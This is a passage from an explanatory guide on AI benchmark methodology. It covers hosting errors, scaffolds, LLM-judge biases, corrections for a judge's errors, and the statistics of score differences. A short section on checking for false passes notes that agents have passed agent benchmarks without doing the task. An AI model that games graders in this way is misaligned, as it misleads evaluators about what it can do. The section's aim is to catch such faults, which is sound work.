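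Most of the errors that remain in version 4.0 are refusals and replies that exceed the limit on output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 had particular trouble, sometimes reaching the time or output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A setting that allows 128,000 output tokens might have helped, but the maintainers had not turned it on. Sonnet 5's score therefore partly reflects how long its replies are, and a user who can raise the limit may get better results.

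### Interfaces and hosting companies

Evaluators usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests over the internet. Many companies support OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so it is convenient for testing many models, but it can leave out features that a model relies on. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API. The developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and Chat Completions on tau-bench, which tests agents in conversations with a simulated user.

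An open model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. When Epoch AI compared hosts on GPQA Diamond, some rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, so these hosts' scores fell substantially even though the model had never replied to the questions in those requests.

Token limits caused other errors. Some hosts cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised, even when Epoch AI had asked for a higher one. The open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, so Epoch AI had to leave out several hosts that did not allow that many. A few requests ran past the default time limit of ten minutes. Occasionally a model repeated part of its reply until it reached the token limit, which is probably the model's fault rather than the host's.

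Errors that produce no warning are harder to catch. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, was not correctly passing the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss to Amazon Bedrock. The model performed the same at all three effort levels, so an evaluator who used only that host might have concluded that more reasoning did not help.

Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, a newer model, than with established ones such as Qwen3. Independent testers want to publish results soon after a model's release, which is when hosting bugs are most likely. An early independent score well below the developer's own is therefore weak evidence that the developer exaggerated.

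### A common scaffold or the best available one

Epoch AI considers a simple, standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models. To find out what the best models can do, it says, evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code. They also need strong elicitation, which means making a serious effort to bring out a model's best performance with suitable prompts, tools and computing budget.

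A common scaffold gives every model the same conditions, but these may suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning during a task, so a scaffold that deletes it tests them under conditions unlike those in training. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models with the settings developers use in their products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

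The disagreement is partly about what the benchmark should measure. ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. If deciding what to write down is part of the ability under test, the standard scaffold is reasonable. The adapter score is more relevant to someone who wants to know how well the model will learn an unfamiliar task inside OpenAI's products. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize now reports both on its leaderboard, clearly labelled.

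Strong elicitation matters most when a low score would support a claim that a model *cannot* do something. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% could have been taken as evidence that it could not learn these games, but changing two settings and then using a better scaffold showed that it could. A high score from an elaborate scaffold is also easy to misread. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with a scaffold that let it write and run code, and the model built its own tools for each game. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

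Adapting the scaffold to each model also risks overfitting. If engineers keep adjusting it until the benchmark score rises, some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. As with prompts, they should develop the scaffold on separate tasks and put similar effort into every model. They should also give every model the same computing budget.

The firm with the bug reports should test the product its engineers would use, with the same tools and limits, rather than a minimal scaffold or the best one experts could build. If it later changes the scaffold, it should run the test again, even if the model stays the same.

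### Checking the setup before the full run

Before paying for a full evaluation, evaluators can check their setup by reproducing a published score with the same model, benchmark version, scaffold, reasoning effort, token limit and other settings. A model that writes long replies is a good choice because it is more likely to reveal a hidden token limit. Evaluators should also run the reference solutions in the same containers as the full test, with as many running at once, to find out whether the computers can handle the load.

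For an open model, the developer's own API can serve as the standard of comparison. Epoch AI warns that these APIs often have weaker data security guarantees than other hosts, which is a problem if the tasks are private. Evaluators can first compare the developer's API with another host on a public benchmark, then send the private tasks only to the more secure of the two.

A small mismatch may be chance. Epoch AI's repeated runs of gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond varied by several points, and evaluators usually average between 8 and 32 runs of that benchmark. A persistent gap of ten points would be a reason to stop and look for a fault. A match is reassuring but not conclusive, since an error that raises the score can hide one that lowers it. Evaluators should therefore also read the logs of the failed attempts and sort them by cause:

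| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The host rejected the request or returned an error | Infrastructure | Retry until it works, or change host |
| The reply is empty or stops before the agreed token limit | Infrastructure | Check the host's settings and rerun |
| The reply reaches the agreed token limit | Model or limit | Rerun some cases with a higher limit, and look for endless repetition |
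| The system shut down the container for using too much memory | Model or limit | Rerun with a higher ceiling to see whether the result changes |
| The agent ran out of time | Any of these | Check whether it was working or waiting for a slow reply |
| The agent finished, but its work failed the tests | Usually the model | Count it as a failure, unless the task or grader is faulty |

If the time or memory limit is a deliberate part of the test, exceeding it should count as a failure. Evaluators should set such rules before they see the full results and apply them to every model.

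Leaving out infrastructure failures can also distort the score. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it solved. Tasks that need a lot of memory or long replies are more likely to crash, and they may be harder than the rest. In Anthropic's experiment, most runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, so leaving them out would have made the model look better than it was. It is safer to fix the fault, rerun those tasks and report how many still could not run.

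## Choosing a grader and measuring its mistakes

Once the models have finished their attempts, a grader has to turn each one into a pass or a fail. Most benchmarks use one or more of four kinds:

| Grader | How it decides | Main cost | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Compares the reply with an answer on file | Writing the answer key | A lucky guess | A correct answer in an unexpected form |
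| Test suite | Runs the finished work and checks what it does | Writing the tests | A mistake that no test covers | Correct work that lacks a detail the task never mentioned |
| LLM judge | Reads the work and applies written instructions | Checking the judge against people | Wrong work that is long, confident or in a familiar style | Correct work that the judge misreads |
| Human graders | Read the work and apply written instructions | Hours of skilled time | An error that a tired or inexpert grader overlooks | Work that falls short of one grader's personal standard |

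LLM judges are popular because they can grade essays, reports and conversations cheaply. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 judge models, from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. If each attempt and its instructions total 2,000 tokens, reading 1,000 attempts costs between $0.30 and $10, plus the cost of any reasoning by the judge. A person who needs ten minutes per attempt would take about 167 hours.

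Anthropic recommends code-based graders where they work, LLM judges where grading needs more flexibility, and people mainly to check the other graders. For LLM judges, it suggests grading each criterion separately and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

Anthropic also advises grading what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody expected. Even then, the designer has to decide what counts as success. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the task as written. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer, but an airline might not count it as a success.

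### How Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code from a published paper and asks it to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. Opus 4.5's score on the benchmark's hardest version rose from 42% to 95% within days, in two steps that Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports separately:

| Scaffold | Grading | Score |
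|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, the benchmark's standard scaffold | Automatic | 42% |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand, with one task removed | 95% |

The new scaffold therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the rise, and the grading and task fixes account for the rest. The split might have been different if the researchers had fixed the grading first, but we can't check this because Kapoor gives no corrected score for CORE-Agent. The new scaffold also didn't help every model, as Opus 4.1's score fell from 51% to 42% when it moved to Claude Code.

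Some of the grading errors came from a rule that looked reasonable. The designers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range calculated to contain the next result. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so any rounding difference counted as an error. In Anthropic's example, the reference answer was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. Other tasks had instructions that an agent could reasonably interpret in more than one way. The removed task needed a dataset that was no longer online.

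These faults did little visible harm when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. The corrected score is also hard to compare with others, because the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a hand-corrected figure only for Opus 4.5, and the same rules may have marked other agents' correct answers wrong.

Numerical thresholds need similar care. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which the instructions were to reach a stated score but only higher scores passed, so a model that followed the instructions and stopped at the target failed.

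### Checking for false passes

On some agent benchmarks, agents have passed without doing the task. Designers can catch many of these grading faults before release by grading two kinds of fake submission for every task.

The first test submission is empty, with no reply and no changed files. If it passes, the grader may be checking only that nothing has gone wrong. Sometimes the agent is right to change nothing, for example when a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid. The grader should then also require the agent to explain the refusal, or an agent that crashes at the start will get credit.

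The second is a deliberately wrong submission that looks plausible. For a booking task, it could be a message saying the flight is booked when the database has no reservation. For a research report, it could have the right headings and invented findings. If the grader is an LLM judge, some wrong submissions should be long and confident and cite sources that don't exist.

If a grader fails all 100 wrong submissions written to test it, its true false-pass rate for submissions of that kind could still be about 3%. The rate could be higher for real agents, whose mistakes may be subtler.

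### What sways an LLM judge

Many benchmarks ask an LLM judge to pick the better of two answers. The order of the answers shouldn't matter, so evaluators can test for order bias by swapping them and asking again.

Norman and colleagues measured order bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of general questions and answers. A judge with no order bias should choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Flash and Qwen both gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the same comparison, so repetition alone would not have revealed their bias.

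Newer judges seem less sensitive to the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that swapping the answers had little effect on five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. To separate bias from chance, they also sent each original prompt twice. If a judge changes 3% of its verdicts when the same prompt is repeated and 10% when the answers are swapped, the order accounts for the other 7 percentage points.

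However, a good result on one kind of material may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split in Norman's test. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which swapping the order changed its verdict, and it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. Graders can also be inconsistent on long answers. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts after a swap on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset.

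How much order bias harms a ranking depends on which pairs it affects. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which had judges compare texts that teachers had ranked by difficulty, found order bias mostly on pairs close in quality. It also found that a judge's overall order bias poorly predicted how accurately it ranked the texts. The usual precaution is to judge each pair in both orders and call the result a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the cost and doesn't always help. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that a swapping strategy lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11 points.

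The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. But they used ordinary pairs, in which a longer answer may also be a better one. *Judging the Judges* tested five judges on answers lengthened with filler. Three, including Llama, preferred the padded version, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. All five usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was missing something.

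Tone can affect some cheap judges more than length does. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. These models then usually chose an answer that its writer had deliberately made less clear, although some people would also mark down a maths solution for an angry tone.

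Judges may also favour answers from their own developer's models. This is harder to measure, because a strong model that rates its own answers highly may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgements of their quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) also controls for quality, and finds that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effect was about the size of a 0.02 score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it matters mainly when comparing models with similar scores.

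The effect persists in newer models. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency towards models of the same family when Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 acted as judges. Choosing a judge from a fourth company doesn't fully solve the problem, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like themselves. A panel of judges from several families at least makes it less likely that one preference decides the result.

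### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to check a judge is to count how often it agrees with people, but a high agreement rate can hide its mistakes. If 94% of answers are correct, a judge that passes every answer agrees with a perfect human grader 94% of the time and detects no errors.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader awards a pass, then

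κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judge that passes everything has pₒ = pₑ = 0.94, so its kappa is 0.

Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of that gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The 85% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and the kappa apparently includes them.

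A judge can also be good at one kind of grading and poor at another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges for agreement with people's preferences on MT-Bench, but 20th on JudgeBench, where the judge has to identify the objectively correct answer. Evaluators therefore need to check a judge on the kind of work it will grade.

### The Prompt Lottery study

The wording of the judge's instructions also causes errors. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took existing judge prompts for 12 datasets and had a language model reword each one in four ways. For example, a judge told to decide whether a response is "understandable" was instead told to decide whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Five judge models then graded the same material with all five wordings.

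When the prompt stayed the same, repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89 (using a version of kappa for more than two sets of grades). When the wording changed, agreement fell to 0.24 by the study's headline figure, or about 0.40 by the averages in its results table. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, because "clear and easy" is arguably a slightly higher standard than "understandable". But agreement was 0.80 among ten people who graded with the same sets of instructions.

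The researchers also checked whether the wording changed the ranking of four models:

| What the judge graded | Rank positions that changed between wordings | Changes of top model, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers (SQuAD v2) | 43.3% | 3 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 40.0% | 2 |
| Conversations with assigned personas | 10.0% | 2 |
| Conversations on set topics (Topical-Chat) | 10.0% | 1 |
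| Everyday conversations (DailyDialog) | 0% | 0 |

The SQuAD v2 result is surprising because its questions have reference answers, and the judges were more consistent when grading correctness than when grading open-ended quality. The four models may have been so close on SQuAD that small changes in the grades reordered them. Even so, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third depending on the wording, and an evaluator who tried only one wording would not have seen that variation.

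These results are consistent with Hua and colleagues' finding that an LLM judge made scores more stable across prompts. They varied the prompts for the models under test, and their judge only had to decide whether a reply matched a known answer. On that easier task, replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed each model's average score by less than a point. On other tasks, the choice of judge can matter more than prompt wording. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributes 44% of the variance in one safety test to judges disagreeing about particular items, and less than 5% to prompt wording.

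Subasic and colleagues recommend combining the verdicts from several wordings. Keeping only the verdicts that more than half of the wordings produced gave the best match with human scores. But on tasks with more than two possible grades, about 41% of cases had no such majority, so part of the improvement probably came from leaving out difficult cases. Averaging all five verdicts keeps every attempt in the score and still matched human scores better than taking the most common verdict.

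### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Kappa combines both kinds of mistake in one number. To correct a score, evaluators need to measure them separately:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of correct attempts that the judge passes.
- **Specificity** is the share of wrong attempts that the judge fails.

Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of 1,000 attempts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It passes 540 of the 600 correct attempts and, by mistake, 20 of the 400 wrong ones. The score is 560 out of 1,000, or 56%. In general,

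observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.56 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.51 / 0.85, which is 60% again. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

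The same judge can raise one model's score and lower another's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that weak models benefit from false passes because they produce many wrong answers, while strong models lose more to false fails. With the error rates above, the two kinds of mistake cancel out for a model with a true pass rate of one-third. A model with a true pass rate of 20% would score 22%.

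Kappa also depends on the share of attempts that succeed, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. This judge would have a kappa of 0.84 on the model that succeeds 60% of the time, but only 0.45 on one that succeeds 95% of the time. A published kappa is therefore not enough to correct a score on a different set of attempts.

### When the judge treats models differently

If the judge makes the same errors on every model, the order stays the same but the differences shrink. The difference between two observed rates is

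difference in true rates × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the multiplier is 0.85, so every difference between models' scores shrinks by 15%. Two models with true rates of 60% and 50% would score 56% and 47.5%, a gap of 8.5 points instead of 10.

Unequal errors can reverse the order. Suppose model B writes in a style that the judge likes, so it passes more of B's answers, whether right or wrong:

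| Model | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 95% | 56% |
| B | 55% | 95% | 85% | 59% |

Correcting both scores with A's error rates would make things worse, because B's score would rise to about 64%. Correcting B's score with B's own error rates returns it to 55%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two LLM judges ranked a pair of models in the wrong order on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma.

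Correcting both models with the same error rates made this worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind under the first judge instead of 12.7. Using separate rates brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points. For Gemma, the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09. The correction divides by that sum minus 1, or about 0.09, which greatly magnified sampling error.

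Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing a judge's error rates. They show that the correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between the human-graded sample and the full test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. But Fiedler's results show that these error rates may differ from one model to another, and checking this requires human grades for each model.

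A different correction starts from the human grades instead:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all attempts − judge's pass rate in the sample).

If the judge is nearly useless, the weight λ is close to zero and the human result barely changes. With λ at 1, if people pass 62% of a sample and the judge passes 57% of the same sample and 56% of all attempts, the estimate is 61%. In Fiedler's biology example, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. When a judge is this poor, replacing it or having people grade more answers is better than relying on a correction.

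### How to calibrate a judge

Evaluators can measure a judge's errors as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a pass, then finish adjusting the judge's prompt on examples that won't be used again.
2. Draw a random sample of each model's attempts, including ones that the judge passed.
3. Have at least two qualified people grade each attempt separately, without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict.
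4. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance. For example, a third expert decides, and any attempt that the expert cannot settle stays marked as unresolved.
5. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each model, and publish the counts behind them.
6. Correct each model's score with its own error rates, and include the uncertainty in those rates in the error bar.
7. Report the result with all unresolved attempts counted as passes, and again with all of them counted as failures.

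As with audits of broken tasks, checking mainly the answers the judge marked as failures would skew the result. Evaluators who do this have to weight the results to match the original proportions of passes and failures, or the judge will seem less sensitive than it is.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. Let p be the observed rate over n attempts, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and f the specificity. If a separate human-graded sample contains m₁ correct attempts and m₀ wrong ones, the standard error of t is approximately

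√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + f − 1).

In the example with 1,000 attempts, suppose people also grade 200 other attempts and find 120 correct and 80 wrong. The corrected score is 60%, give or take 5.7 points at the 95% level. The uncorrected score would be 56%, give or take 3.1 points, a narrower range that excludes the true value.

The 200 human grades alone would give 60%, give or take 6.8 points, so the judge adds only a little precision here. Even if the judge graded unlimited attempts, the margin would still be about 4.4 points, because the 200 human grades limit how precisely we can estimate its error rates.

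A weaker judge might not help. Lee's analysis implies that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than the human sample alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, and none met their standard on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

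### When experts disagree

All these calculations treat the human verdict as the truth. If experts make mistakes, a perfect judge will appear to make some too. Suppose 60% of attempts are correct, and the experts misgrade 5% of the correct attempts and 5% of the incorrect ones. A judge that is always right would seem to have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 93%.

Pooling several people's verdicts reduces this kind of error. Messing describes a task in which nine people judged which of two countries 50 texts favoured. Their agreement was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. If r is the reliability of one grader, a standard formula for the combined reliability of k graders is

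kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.38, three graders reach 0.65 and nine reach 0.85, which matches the figure Messing reports for the group. Individual combinations of LLM judge, prompt and temperature matched the human majority between 66% and 84% of the time, and verdicts averaged over judges and temperatures matched it 80% of the time. The LLMs were most often wrong on the texts where their verdicts varied most, so these texts are good candidates for extra human review. Evaluators should still calculate the judge's error rates from the random sample.

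More graders won't help if the experts are applying different standards. One engineer may reject any patch that is hard to read, while another cares only whether it works. The evaluator can choose one standard and write it into the instructions, or grade readability and correctness separately. If reasonable experts still disagree, publishing the vote split is more informative than treating a two-to-one majority as unanimous. When experts are split on a patch, a judge that gives the same grade as either side hasn't clearly made a mistake.

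## Working out whether a difference in scores is real

Even with sound tasks and an accurate grader, one model can outscore another by luck. It may have answered better than usual on that run, or the designer may have happened to pick tasks that suit it. Evaluators can use statistics to estimate how large a gap luck could produce, provided they account for every source of luck.

### The margin around one score

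Suppose a model has a chance p of passing a task drawn at random from the population that the benchmark represents. Each result is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is the square root of that:

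SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

About 95% of random errors are smaller than 1.96 standard errors. For a model that scores 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or 3.0 points, so the 95% margin is 5.9 points. The interval runs from about 71% to 83%, wide enough to contain the whole range of results Epoch AI got for gpt-oss with different prompts.

This formula is only for pass-or-fail results. If a benchmark gives partial credit, the evaluator should use the variance of the actual scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that the Llama 3 technical report used the pass-or-fail formula for partial credit too, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide.

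On small benchmarks, the standard method usually gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In the extreme case where a model passes 30 out of 30 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. But a model with a true pass rate of 90% would pass all 30 about 4% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, gives a range of 89% to 100%.

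### Luck in the tasks and luck in the runs

Suppose two models each score 50% on a single run of a benchmark. One passes the same half of the tasks every time, while the other has a 50% chance of passing each task. The formula gives both scores the same standard error.

Running the steady model again would change nothing, because the only luck in its score is in which tasks the designer chose. For the erratic model, all the luck is in the runs, and averaging over more of them removes it. Most models are somewhere in between. Miller separates the two parts:

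SE² = (T + R / K) / n.

Here T is how much the model's chance of passing varies from task to task, R is the average variance between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs per task. Adding tasks reduces the whole expression, but adding runs per task reduces only R / K.

In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes T = 1/12 and R = 1/6. With 198 tasks, the standard errors would be:

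| Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 2.1 points |

Four runs remove half of the variance, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it.

A common mistake is to count ten runs of 198 tasks as 1,980 independent results. In this example, that would give a standard error of 1.1 points, half the correct figure. The evaluator should average the ten results for each task, then calculate the standard error from the 198 averages. According to Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, the open-source framework Inspect does this correctly when users ask for repeated runs.

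For a claim about these 198 questions alone, T drops out of the formula.

Some evaluators try to avoid random variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token. Miller advises against this unless users will also run the model that way. On a true-or-false question, a model with a 70% chance of answering correctly would always be right, and one with a 40% chance would always be wrong. In the example above, this would triple T, which rerunning cannot reduce. It can also change the average score. If the chances of a correct answer were spread evenly between one-third and 1 across questions, the same model's score would rise from 67% to 75%.

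### 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified

Luck can affect an agent's results more than those of a model answering exam questions, because each step an agent takes depends on the ones before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect with three open models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, one of them zero. Each of these 12 setups attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total.

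A setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, DeepSWE-preview scored from 28.8% to 32.4% in the simpler scaffold, at the temperature its developers recommend. The standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.5 points. If two identical agents with that much variation each ran the benchmark once, their scores would differ by more than two points about a third of the time. A developer who ran one agent ten times and published only the best result would gain about 2.3 points on average.

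Setting the temperature to zero did not make the results repeatable, because the software and hardware that run a model introduce small differences. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens both times, then began its next sentence with "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. The first attempt looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. A temperature of zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in the simpler scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who chose it for repeatability would have underestimated the model.

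Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about nine runs to reliably detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. These run counts apply only to claims about the same 500 tasks. For DeepSWE-preview, which scores 31.4%, the standard error in estimating its score on new tasks of the same kind is 2.1 points with one run and would still be 1.8 points with unlimited runs.

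### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If two models attempt different tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If they attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can get a smaller standard error by comparing their scores task by task. A hard task lowers both scores, so part of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out.

Suppose model A passes 400 of 500 tasks (80%) and model B passes 415 (83%). They get the same result on most tasks, which says nothing about which is better. B passes 45 tasks that A fails, and A passes 30 that B fails. If b and c stand for these two counts, the standard error of the difference is

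√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(75 − 0.45) / 500 = 1.7 points.

The 95% interval for B's lead is −0.4 to 6.4 points. Ignoring the pairing would give −1.8 to 7.8. The paired interval is about 30% narrower at no extra cost, although it still includes zero, so B's lead could be luck. For scores with partial credit, Miller gives a more general formula:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

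where r is the correlation between the two models' results on the same tasks. Here r is about 0.5. Outsiders can calculate it only if both developers publish their results for each task as well as the totals.

The difference between two models' scores can be statistically significant even when their error bars overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap can mislead readers. On APEX-Agents, a test of professional work, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% ± 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.6% ± 4.9. These intervals overlap, but if they are 95% intervals, the margin on the difference is √(4.7² + 4.9²), or 6.8 points, slightly less than the 6.9-point gap. Comparing the two models' scores task by task would probably make the result clearer. Opus 5.5, at 73.5% ± 4.9, is too close to Sonnet to tell from these figures which is better.

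Counting how many benchmarks each model wins can also mislead. Miller imagines two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. Dreadnought wins two of the three, but after a proper analysis, Galleon's lead on MATH is the only one that can't easily be put down to luck, partly because MATH has 5,000 questions and HumanEval has only 164.

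### Tasks that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating one question into ten languages. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get every question about it wrong. Evaluators then need to treat each group as a cluster and add a term for how closely results within a cluster move together:

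SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. If results within clusters are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single question.

Miller calculated the correction using real results from Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
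|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP's 9,622 questions are therefore only about as informative as 1,000 independent questions, and MGSM's 2,500 are only about as informative as 700. Anyone who tests a model on part of such a benchmark should sample whole clusters rather than single questions.

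SWE-bench tasks may also be clustered, since they come from 12 projects and a model that knows one project's code well may do better on all of that project's bugs. But the clustered formula is unreliable with so few clusters. Adding tasks from new projects would help more than adding tasks from the same 12.

### How many tasks are enough?

Designers can estimate how many tasks they need before writing them. Suppose they want to tell a model with a true pass rate of 80% from one with 83%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't.

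To count as a detection, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.03 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 0.03² ≈ 2,600 tasks per model.

Pairing replaces the sum in brackets with the variance of the difference on each task. In the 500-task example, the models disagreed on 15% of tasks, which makes this variance about 0.149 and reduces n to about 1,300. Repeated runs reduce it further. If luck between runs accounts for 0.05 of the 0.149 for each model, five runs per task cut the variance to 0.069:

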